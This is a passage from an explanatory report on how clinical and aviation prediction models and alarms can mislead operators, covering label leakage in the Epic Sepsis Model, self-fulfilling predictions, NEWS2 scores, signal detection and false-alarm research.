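A stated risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. At the new hospital, the odds should be about 0.07, a risk of about 6%, but the screen still shows 20%.

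Changes in practice can do as much damage. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so a model can learn to associate having a lactate result, whatever its value, with higher risk. If a hospital then starts testing every emergency patient, the model raises its risk estimates for all of them, although they are no sicker than patients were before the rule. If a hospital stops ordering a test that used to mark the sickest patients, the model can underestimate their risk.

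Nobody can detect either kind of shift from a single patient, because a patient will probably not develop sepsis whether the risk is 6% or 20%. The hospital's analysts, rather than the nurse on duty, have to collect the outcomes of a few hundred patients with similar scores and compare them with the forecasts.

### Wrong labels and leaked suspicion

A model can also accurately predict the wrong event. A label such as "transfer to intensive care" partly records what staff decided, as the eCARTv5 ward model illustrated. Sepsis is even harder to label because no single test determines whether a patient has it. Developers have to define it using billing codes, laboratory values, treatments or a combination, and each definition identifies a somewhat different group of patients. A clinician who sees "sepsis" beside a number on the screen cannot tell which definition the model uses.

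A related fault arises when a model's inputs reflect what staff already suspect. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders a blood culture at 2 p.m. The order raises the model's sepsis score at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 4. In a test on past records, the model appears to have predicted sepsis nearly two hours ahead, but on the ward the alert concerns a patient the doctor is already treating. Researchers call this label leakage, because information that follows from the diagnosis has leaked into the data the model uses to predict it.

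### The Epic Sepsis Model

Both faults affected Epic's first sepsis model, which was released in 2018 and which hundreds of US hospitals had switched on. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk, shown as a score from 0 to 100. The inputs included antibiotics. According to Karandeep Singh, who later helped test the model, its developers had counted every case billed as sepsis and had set the onset as the time when a clinician intervened. Singh objected in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that such a model learns to predict when clinicians recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases.

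In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, which had not supplied any of the training data. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis using federal surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs, and 2,552 stays (7%) met that definition.

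The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. These included 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Sepsis was present in 12% of the flagged stays (the positive predictive value). Only 183 of the 843 involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert might have sped up treatment in about one flagged stay in 38.

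In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic disputed the findings. The company called the test configuration hypothetical and said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It said doctors and nurses on the wards could use a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

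The threshold argument addresses only part of the criticism, because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and raising the threshold would have lowered the sensitivity below 33%. The 183 patients support Epic's case better, although a hospital would have to decide whether finding them is worth reviewing thousands of others. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under Epic's definition of sepsis.

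Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that Epic also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Later that year, Epic (2021) publicised an independent study that found faster antibiotics and better outcomes. These findings are compatible with a low AUROC, because an alert that ranks patients poorly may still help if it makes staff look at some of them earlier. But an association with fewer deaths is weak evidence by itself, because hospitals often improve several parts of their sepsis care at once.

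In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Michigan researchers Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then measured the leakage in 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They noted when staff first gave antibiotics or fluids, measured lactate or took a blood culture. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff took at least one of these steps before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then scored the model three times, each time removing more of the predictions made late in the illness.

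| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does slightly worse than random scoring. Its positive predictive value is about the same as the share of all patients with sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave almost no information. The order for a blood culture mattered most. Predictions made before it had an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.61 for those made before staff ordered fluids. Leakage may not account for the whole drop, because records are also thinner early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool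 for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's inputs probably encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with timing in 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The median lead time was zero minutes, so at least half of the alerts gave staff no advance warning.

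By then Epic had a replacement, which it released in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan results appeared. Version 2 uses gradient boosting, the method behind eCARTv5, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. It is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. According to company documents obtained by STAT (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*), it relies less on antibiotic orders. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the inputs still include medicines given and procedures, so some leakage remains possible.

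The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues is the largest independent test of the new version described in this report. It used scores from live operation and covered 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four US health systems, 3.3% of them with sepsis. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old model, which ran silently in the background, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new model's AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, so it had much less of the leakage that undermined the first version.

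False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The researchers did not set out to measure whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

This test has a weakness that is hard to remove, because Sepsis-3 identifies a suspected infection by the cultures and antibiotics that staff order. A patient whom nobody treated therefore cannot count as a case. An alert may also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which help the patient meet the definition, so the alert appears correct partly because someone acted on it. The share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four systems, which suggests that this effect was small.

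### Predictions that change their own outcome

Operators act on forecasts, and their actions can make a forecast wrong or right. If a controller sees a predicted conflict between two aircraft and turns one of them, they may pass 12 miles apart. A log that only compares forecasts with outcomes then records a false alarm. Researchers call a prediction self-defeating when the response to it prevents the event.

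A self-defeating model can appear less accurate the more harm it helps prevent. Suppose a model marks 100 patients as high-risk, of whom 40 would have a heart attack, and 900 as low-risk, of whom 45 would. Its AUROC is 0.70, counting ties as half. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, so only 20 of them have heart attacks. The AUROC falls to 0.61, and the model appears to overstate this group's risk by a factor of two. A hospital that judged the model on accuracy alone might stop using it.

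The opposite case is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model of six-month survival from past records and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the policy withholds treatment from the patients who would have gained most and gives it to those who gain little.

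In an invented example, when everyone at the hospital received radiotherapy, 60 of every 100 patients with slow tumours and 40 of every 100 with fast tumours survived six months. Suppose radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, and only 20 of every 100 patients with fast tumours survive without it. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60 of every 100 for slow tumours and falls to 20 for fast ones. Twenty more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die within six months, yet the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. When a patient with a poor forecast dies early, the forecast seems to the doctor to have been right.

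In this example, a calibration check would reveal a problem, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. If the hospital retrained the model on its new records, the model would predict 20% and pass the check, and the harm done by the policy would look like the natural course of the disease.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, then it has made no difference to outcomes. Either no patient's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. Stable calibration, which hospitals might take as a sign of success, would in that setting mean that the model was useless for choosing treatment.

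A change in the AUROC is just as hard to interpret. If a hospital that treated nobody starts treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, the AUROC falls and patients benefit. The AUROC also falls if a hospital that treated everybody withdraws an effective treatment from low-risk patients, which leaves those patients worse off. To tell these cases apart, a hospital needs to know how it treated patients before it had the model. The proofs don't cover models with many inputs or hospitals whose earlier treatment varied between patients, but the heart-attack and radiotherapy examples don't depend on unusual medical practices.

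The operator's screen shows none of this. A patient whom treatment saved looks the same as one who was never in danger, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other choice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is less reliable, because other policies may change in the same period. The researchers also suggest building models that predict the outcome under each treatment separately. For the radiotherapy patients, such a model would have shown which tumours responded.

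### What an average reliability figure hides

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens warned in 2000 against taking a reliability figure such as 0.997 at face value, because it estimates a mean and reliability can vary widely around it. They added that automation can also fail because a situation doesn't meet the designer's assumptions, and that an overall probability of failure describes this kind of failure poorly.

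Suppose a conflict forecast is correct 99% of the time overall. If aircraft fly straight in 95% of cases and the forecast is right in 99.9% of those, it is right in only about 82% of the cases where they manoeuvre. A controller who uses the 99% figure to decide how often to check the forecast will check too often in quiet traffic and not often enough when aircraft are turning to avoid a storm.

The Epic model's results also vary from hospital to hospital. Published AUROCs for the original version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, though part of that spread comes from differences in how researchers tested it. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with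 several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that the results of several Epic prediction tools were more variable in use, and generally lower, than the company had reported.

Tuning the new version on local data did not remove the differences, as the 2026 results from Wong and colleagues show.

| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score |
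|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 30 would be well above the alert threshold in Michigan but below the one at Emory, so a nurse who moved between them would have to relearn the scale. The model also did better at the two systems where most cases began in the emergency department. The researchers think it probably detects infections that patients arrive with more easily than sepsis that develops during a stay. Earlier work also found the latter harder to predict. If so, a hospital-wide performance figure overstates how well the model works for a patient who has been on a ward for a week.

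The result also depends on what the researchers count. A patient in the Michigan group typically received 93 scores, and the table counts a success for the model if any score before the onset of sepsis crossed the threshold. A nurse usually has to judge one score at one moment. When the researchers counted each score separately and checked whether sepsis followed at any later point in the stay, Emory's AUROC dropped from 0.90 to 0.76. Across the four systems, sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold.

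## How readings become a score and a score becomes an alarm

Software can combine an anaesthetist's readings of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and exhaled carbon dioxide into a single shape or a single score. The shape keeps every reading on the screen, but the score may hide some of them. A designer can then choose the score at which an alarm sounds, and a busy operator may notice only the alarm.

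### Several readings in one shape

A polygon display gives each variable a spoke running out from a common centre. The software scales the spokes so that normal values all lie the same distance from the centre, marks the current values and joins the marks with lines. Four normal readings make a square standing on one corner. If blood pressure falls by 30%, its corner moves inwards by 30% and the square becomes a kite, so the anaesthetist can see that something has changed without reading a number.

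Researchers call a visual property that arises only from the combination of parts, such as the symmetry of the square, an emergent feature. The designer's layout determines which features emerge. Suppose a patient is bleeding, so that heart rate rises by 30% while blood pressure falls by 30%. With four spokes at right angles, the area of the polygon is

½ (*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)

where *a* and *c* are the lengths along one pair of opposite spokes and *b* and *d* the lengths along the other pair. If heart rate and blood pressure are opposite each other, the area is ½ × (1.3 + 0.7) × (1 + 1), or 2, exactly as it was when all four readings were normal. An anaesthetist who judged by size would miss the change and would have to recognise the kite instead. If the two variables are on neighbouring spokes, the same bleeding produces a different shape.

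Operators also need to read single values, for instance to decide on a drug dose. Bennett and Flach (1992), in *Graphical Displays*, reviewed research on attention and display formats to see whether one display could serve both purposes. They cautiously concluded that the laboratory results did not rule it out. They also argued that a striking visual feature helps only if it corresponds to something that matters in the patient or the plant, because that is what the operator's task concerns.

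*Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays* (Coury and Boulette, 1992) shows that a polygon display can have both advantages and disadvantages. The researchers trained 20 people to identify which of four states a system was in from the values of four variables. Half saw the values as digits and half as a polygon. The researchers then limited the viewing time to 100%, 50% and 25% of each person's average at the end of training.

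| Viewing time | Correct with digits | Correct with polygon |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 98% | 93% |
| 100% of own average | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 88% | 80% |
| 25% | 58% | 73% |

Without a time limit, people needed about 3.7 seconds with digits and 1.8 seconds with the polygon. They were slightly more accurate with digits until time became very short. Then they were much more accurate with the polygon, even though the polygon group had fewer seconds to respond. The polygon group made errors mostly in ambiguous cases, where the values were close to the border between two states. Those cases depend on small differences in single values, which are hard to pick out when the values have merged into a shape.

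Other studies suggest that joining the values into an object does not itself help. Sanderson, Flach and colleagues (1989), in *Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance*, found that an ordinary bar graph beat an object display when the bars had a strong emergent feature that matched the goal of the task. For example, when bars are scaled to the same normal height, their tops form a straight line, and a single abnormal reading breaks it. The study also failed to replicate earlier results favouring object displays.

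In *Emergent Features and Perceptual Objects*, Holt, Bennett and Flach (2015) later compared four formats for speed and accuracy. A format designed around the structure of the task ranked first, followed by a bar graph, plain letters and numbers, and finally a polar display, which plots readings around a centre as a polygon does. Haarbauer (2001) found more favourable results for single-object displays in a medical study of three diagnosis tasks. The most unified format did best when the variables were equally useful for the diagnosis, and it kept a smaller lead when some variables mattered more than others. The polygon is therefore one option among several, best suited to quick judgements about clear-cut states.

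### Adding up points

A score condenses readings further than a shape does, because the operator cannot recover the readings from the total. The standard example in British hospitals is NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. A nurse records breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two pressure figures), pulse, level of consciousness and temperature, and notes whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Each item adds 0 to 3 points to the total, depending on how far it is from normal, and the maximum is 20.

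The two patients below have the same total.

| Item | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate per minute | 22 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation, breathing air | 97% | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 125 | 0 | 95 | 2 |
| Pulse per minute | 115 | 2 | 80 | 0 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | New confusion | 3 |
| Temperature | 38.5 °C | 1 | 37.0 °C | 0 |
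| Total | | 5 | | 5 |

Patient A has three moderate abnormalities that often accompany a fever. Patient B has no fever and a normal pulse, but has become confused and has low blood pressure. A doctor would probably start with different questions and tests for each patient, but their shared score of 5 doesn't show this difference. Points on the standard chart can add up to 5 in 152 different ways, counting only which items score and how many points each one adds.

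The total can also stay the same while the patient's condition changes. If patient A's temperature falls to 37.5 °C, the score loses a point, and if systolic pressure falls to 105 in the same period, it gains one. A graph of the total would be flat, although the fever has gone and the blood pressure has dropped by 20.

Because the scale assigns points in steps, it hides some changes and exaggerates others. A rise in breathing rate from 12 to 20 adds nothing, while a rise from 20 to 21 adds 2 points. Some patients also have unusual normal readings, so the chart includes a second oxygen scale for certain patients with long-term lung disease. An oxygen saturation of 90% adds 3 points on the main scale but none on the second. If staff choose the wrong scale, the total can be wrong even when every measurement is accurate.

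In NEWS2, staff repeat observations at least every four to six hours if the total is 1 to 4. At 5 or 6, they repeat them at least hourly and ask for an urgent assessment by a clinician. At 7 or more, they ask for an emergency assessment and monitor the patient continuously. Under these rules alone, a patient whose only abnormality was new confusion would score 3 and might wait hours for the next observations. NEWS2 therefore has a separate rule that if any single item scores 3, staff observe the patient at least hourly and a doctor decides whether to do more.

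This rule fixes the worst problem with adding points, which is that one extreme reading among normal ones produces a low total. It makes less difference at higher totals. An item that scores 3 appears in 71 of the 152 ways to reach a total of 5, but that total already calls for an urgent assessment, so the rule does not change the response to patient B. To see how B differs from A, the clinician has to look at the individual points, which appear on a paper chart but not on a screen that displays only the total.

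### Setting the threshold

A score triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. A hospital that alerted staff at a total score of 4 instead of 5 would catch more patients who were about to get worse, but it would also call staff to more patients who were not. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off with four outcomes.

| | Event present or coming | No event |
|---|---|---|
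| Alarm sounds | Hit | False alarm |
| Alarm silent | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of events that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that do so. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the two rates against each other at every threshold. Researchers report the area under this curve, the AUROC, for hospital risk models.

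The theory separates the threshold from how well the software tells events and non-events apart. Its measure of the latter is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and −1 for 16%. A system that catches 84% of events and sounds for 16% of non-events therefore has a *d*′ of 2. If a designer raises its threshold by one standard deviation, it catches 50% of events and sounds for about 2% of non-events, and *d*′ is still 2. The designer has exchanged false alarms for misses, and only better data or a better algorithm could reduce both. The original Epic Sepsis Model had a *d*′ of about 0.5 in its first Michigan test, so no choice of threshold would have made it a good alarm.

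### Why most alarms for rare events are false

The false-alarm rate is easy to misread. It is the share of non-events that set off the alarm, but an operator experiences false alarms as a share of all alarms. The two can be very different when the event is rare. Suppose an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and an alarm catches 99% of events with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 cases there are 100 events, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds for 1% of the other 99,900 cases, which makes 999 false alarms. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are true, or about 9%.

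In general, the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is

*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the base rate. If the designer can cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% without losing hits, the number of false alarms drops to about 100 and half of the alarms are true. The formula gives a rule of thumb for rare events: for half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than the base rate multiplied by the hit rate. An event that happens once in 10,000 cases needs an alarm that is wrong in fewer than one non-event in 10,000.

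The false alarm rate also depends on whether a case is a single check or a patient's whole stay. If a monitor checked each patient 100 times during a stay, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, it would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of patients who never have the event. Successive readings from one patient resemble each other, so the true share would be lower, but a small rate per check can still lead to false alarms for many patients.

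Parasuraman and Hancock apply this reasoning to warnings of collisions between cars in a chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, eds., 1999). They assume a system with a *d*′ of 5, far better than most real alarms, and a base rate of 1 impending collision in 1,000 traffic events. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the system catches 99.2% of impending collisions, yet only 1 alarm in 6 is true. The table compares this threshold with a lower and a higher one, with results calculated from the same formulas for a million events.

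| Impending collisions caught, out of 1,000 | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 | about 28,000 | 3% |
| 992 | 8 | about 5,000 | 17% |
| 933 | 67 | about 230 | 80% |

Catching the last few collisions produces many more false alarms. Going from 992 to 999 hits adds about 23,000. A designer who instead wants four in five alarms to be true has to accept 59 more misses than in the middle row.

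Real base rates can be even lower. Parasuraman and Hancock cite a simulation based on 35,689 pairs of vehicles on a highway in Albuquerque, which estimated 173 crashes for every million times the vehicle in front stopped. At that rate, even if a system caught 99.99% of impending collisions and had a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, only about two in three of its alarms would be correct. They admit that the base rate is uncertain, because drivers usually brake in time and nobody observes what would have happened if they had not.

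They advise first choosing what share of alarms should be true, then setting the threshold to achieve it. They think this share must be above one half for people to pay attention, since earlier research found that people act less often and more slowly on alarms that are usually false. Weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm can justify a much lower share. In the earlier blood pressure example, treatment was justified above a risk of about 3%, so an operator there should obey an alarm that is true only 9% of the time. Designers who reason this way set low thresholds, but their calculation assumes the operator will respond to the hundredth alarm as readily as to the first.

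### Compliance and reliance

An alarm informs the operator both when it sounds and when it is silent. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is not checking or acting while it is silent. A nurse who goes straight to the bedside at every alarm shows high compliance, and one who does other work until an alarm sounds shows high reliance.

Joachim Meyer drew this distinction in papers of 2001 and 2004, and it suggests that the two kinds of error should have separate effects. False alarms should reduce compliance because they make the alarm less believable, and misses should reduce reliance because they make its silence less reassuring. Responding this way would also be sensible, because if an alarm never misses an event, the operator has no reason to check the data until it sounds, even if it often sounds for nothing.

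Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave like this. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials the gauge went out of its permitted range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no help, and three other groups had a spoken alert. The first group's alert was always right, the second's gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the third's missed 32 of the 40 failures and gave no false alarms. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

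| | No alert | Perfect alert | Alert with false alarms | Alert with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to respond after a true alert | 0.91 (same trials, no alert) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Students' *d*′ in detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The misses had the effect Meyer's distinction predicts. When the miss-prone alert sounded, students responded as quickly as those with a perfect alert, because they knew it gave no false alarms. They did not trust its silence, and accepted it in only 5% of the trials in which the alert missed a failure.

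False alarms hurt performance more. Students whose alert gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as students with a perfect alert, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms, and they were worse at detecting failures than students with no alert.

The results of the joystick task count against independence. The researchers measured tracking errors before anything had happened in a trial. During that time, students with the false-alarm-prone alert could safely have ignored the gauge, because the alert never missed a failure. Yet they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alert, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance. Dixon and colleagues also describe an earlier drone simulation in which eye tracking showed that frequent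 false alarms drew people's attention to the raw data.

Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The false-alarm group heard far more alerts, which may have disrupted their tracking directly. False alarms may also give people the general impression that the system is bad, because they are easier to notice than misses, which may be discovered much later or never. Students may also have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert quickly, but their responses were still slow. The experiment had only about eight people in each group, and its results cannot separate these explanations.

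Designers usually have to accept some misses and some false alarms, and lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested this tradeoff with student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*. The pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying, while a traffic display warned them of aircraft that would pass within 3 miles. For one group of 12, the standard alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in each set of 80 aircraft. For another group of 12, an alert with a lower threshold made the same total number of errors, but 4 were misses and 16 were false alarms.

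Here the pilots did better with more false alarms. Their *d*′ in detecting conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the other group, and they tracked more accurately. The better tracking fits the idea of reliance, because pilots who expect few misses can leave the traffic display alone until an alert sounds. There was some cry-wolf effect, in which people respond slowly or not at all because earlier alarms were false. Responses were about a second slower under some conditions, but the overall difference was not significant. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large gain in detection. The two groups were different people, and the group with more false alarms had a slightly better alert, although the researchers doubted that the better alert could account for the gain.

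The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. About 56% of the alerts were true in the students' false-alarm condition, compared with about 70% for the pilots. The students' alert was wrong in 40% of trials and the pilots' in 25%. A moderate number of false alarms may therefore be acceptable in exchange for fewer misses, while a larger number outweighs the alarm's benefit to the operator. Wickens and Colcombe warned against extending their result to systems in which far fewer alerts are true.

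Both experiments also had events in about half of the trials. At that base rate, an alert that sounded at random would be right about half the time, and participants encountered a real event about once a minute. An operator who waits weeks for a true alarm learns about the system under very different conditions.

### The cry-wolf effect at work

Investigators have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some aircraft collisions. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for it in the records of working controllers (*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, 2009). They used radar tracks to check whether each of 495 alerts about conflicts between en route aircraft was true and what the controller did. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

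The researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts missed more true alerts or responded to them later, as would be expected if false alerts taught controllers to ignore the system. Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that these were true alerts, and doing nothing is the right response to a false one. In a conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) covered 497 alerts from five facilities and found that higher rates of false alerts were not associated with more losses of separation.

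Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, which may be the main reason the field results differ from the laboratory ones. A controller watches the traffic continuously and often already knows about a conflict, so the alert serves as a second check and the controller can judge at once whether it is true. The students had to interrupt a demanding task and do arithmetic on an awkward gauge to check an alert. The exception in the field data supports this explanation. When a conflict was difficult to visualise, controllers depended on the alert more but complied with it less. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert algorithms did not need substantial changes, apart from possible help with conflicts of this kind.

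The study compared facilities as they were, so other differences between them could have masked a small effect. A more serious limit is that its false-alert rates were lower than those of many alarms. Even at the worst centre, about two alerts in five were true. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in US en route control were nuisance alerts. About one low-altitude warning in eleven was therefore useful, which is close to the 9% in the worked example.

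These estimates cannot show whether controllers ignored warnings they should have acted on, because the researchers based the estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, but this finding has the same limitation. Many of those alerts were very brief, and a controller has little reason to respond to a warning that disappears almost as soon as it starts. To find a cry-wolf effect, researchers have to separate true alerts from false ones by some means other than the controller's reaction, as the radar study did.

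Some systems are much worse than any in that study. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a control system for West African upper airspace over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false. One cause was a fault in how the system combined position data from different sensors, so its positions for a single aircraft could appear misaligned. Controllers would have heard a true alert about once every six months. They would have had little reason to comply with an alert, however well they could see the traffic.

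The damage may also spread to other alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* considers the case in which a conflict alert has the same sound as warnings about low altitude or restricted airspace. A controller who has learned to ignore the sound may ignore those warnings too, even if they are usually right. An alarm's positive predictive value therefore does not fully predict how people will respond to it, because they may judge it by the record of every alarm that sounds the same.

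The figures for hospital deterioration alerts mostly fall between those for the US and West Africa. About one in seven of eCARTv5's highest scores was followed within a day by death or transfer, and 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by Epic's newer sepsis model had sepsis. In the Epic test, 3.3% of patients had sepsis. At that rate, a model that caught 60% of cases could flag no more than about 2% of the patients without sepsis if at least half of its alerts were to be correct.

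A nurse also has a harder time than a controller judging an alert quickly. The controller has both aircraft on the screen when the alert sounds. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert may be with another patient, and usually has to walk to the bedside, take new readings and perhaps wait for a blood test to find out whether the alert was right. Each false alarm therefore takes several minutes to check, and a true one may look no different when the nurse arrives. Wickens and colleagues did not find cry-wolf behaviour among controllers, but they note that earlier research had linked it to false alarms in health care.

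## How information managers decide what to show and write it up

After an alarm sounds, the operator still has to find the data that explain it. On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged systems all over the aircraft. The crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts on the monitoring display. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the display often directed them to repeat actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak put the aircraft increasingly out of balance. The crew worked out how to land only after they gave up on the list of faults and looked for what still worked.

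The display's software had a response to each fault but could not adjust those responses to the overall situation. An information manager is meant to make those adjustments, so it needs context. As sources, designers have used a model of possible faults, the crew's current task, the reader's job, and a question the reader types.

### The value of one more reading

Extra information can never worsen the decisions of a perfect reasoner with unlimited time, but people take time to read, and a crowded screen can confuse them. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) shows how to calculate when an extra item is worth the time it takes to read. The work dates from 1995 and grew out of Vista, a project to help flight engineers in Houston monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. If something went wrong during an engine burn, the engineers could continue the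 burn, halt it or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing with a bad engine could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean.

The software starts with the live readings, a table of how good or bad each outcome would be, and a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, and it converts readings into a probability for each fault. Vista's networks covered broken sensors as well as broken engines. To value an item that is not yet on the screen, the software takes four steps:

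1. It calculates the probability of each fault from all the data, shown and hidden.
2. It finds the action an expert would choose from the data on the screen.
3. It finds the action the same expert would choose with the extra item added.
4. It compares the expected results of the two actions, using the probabilities from step 1.

Horvitz and Barry call the difference the expected value of revealed information. Suppose that during a burn the screen shows low pressure in a fuel tank, and that on this evidence the chance of a leak is 40%. Halting a healthy burn carries a loss of 30 units, continuing through a leak carries a loss of 100, and the other two outcomes carry none. The expected loss is 0.6 × 30, or 18, for halting and 0.4 × 100, or 40, for continuing, so the engineer should halt. But a hidden trend plot shows the pressure reading oscillating regularly, as it does when a certain type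 of sensor is failing. With all the data, the chance of a leak is only 5%, and the expected loss is 28.5 for halting and 5 for continuing. If the plot changes the engineer's decision from halting to continuing, showing it is worth 23.5 units.

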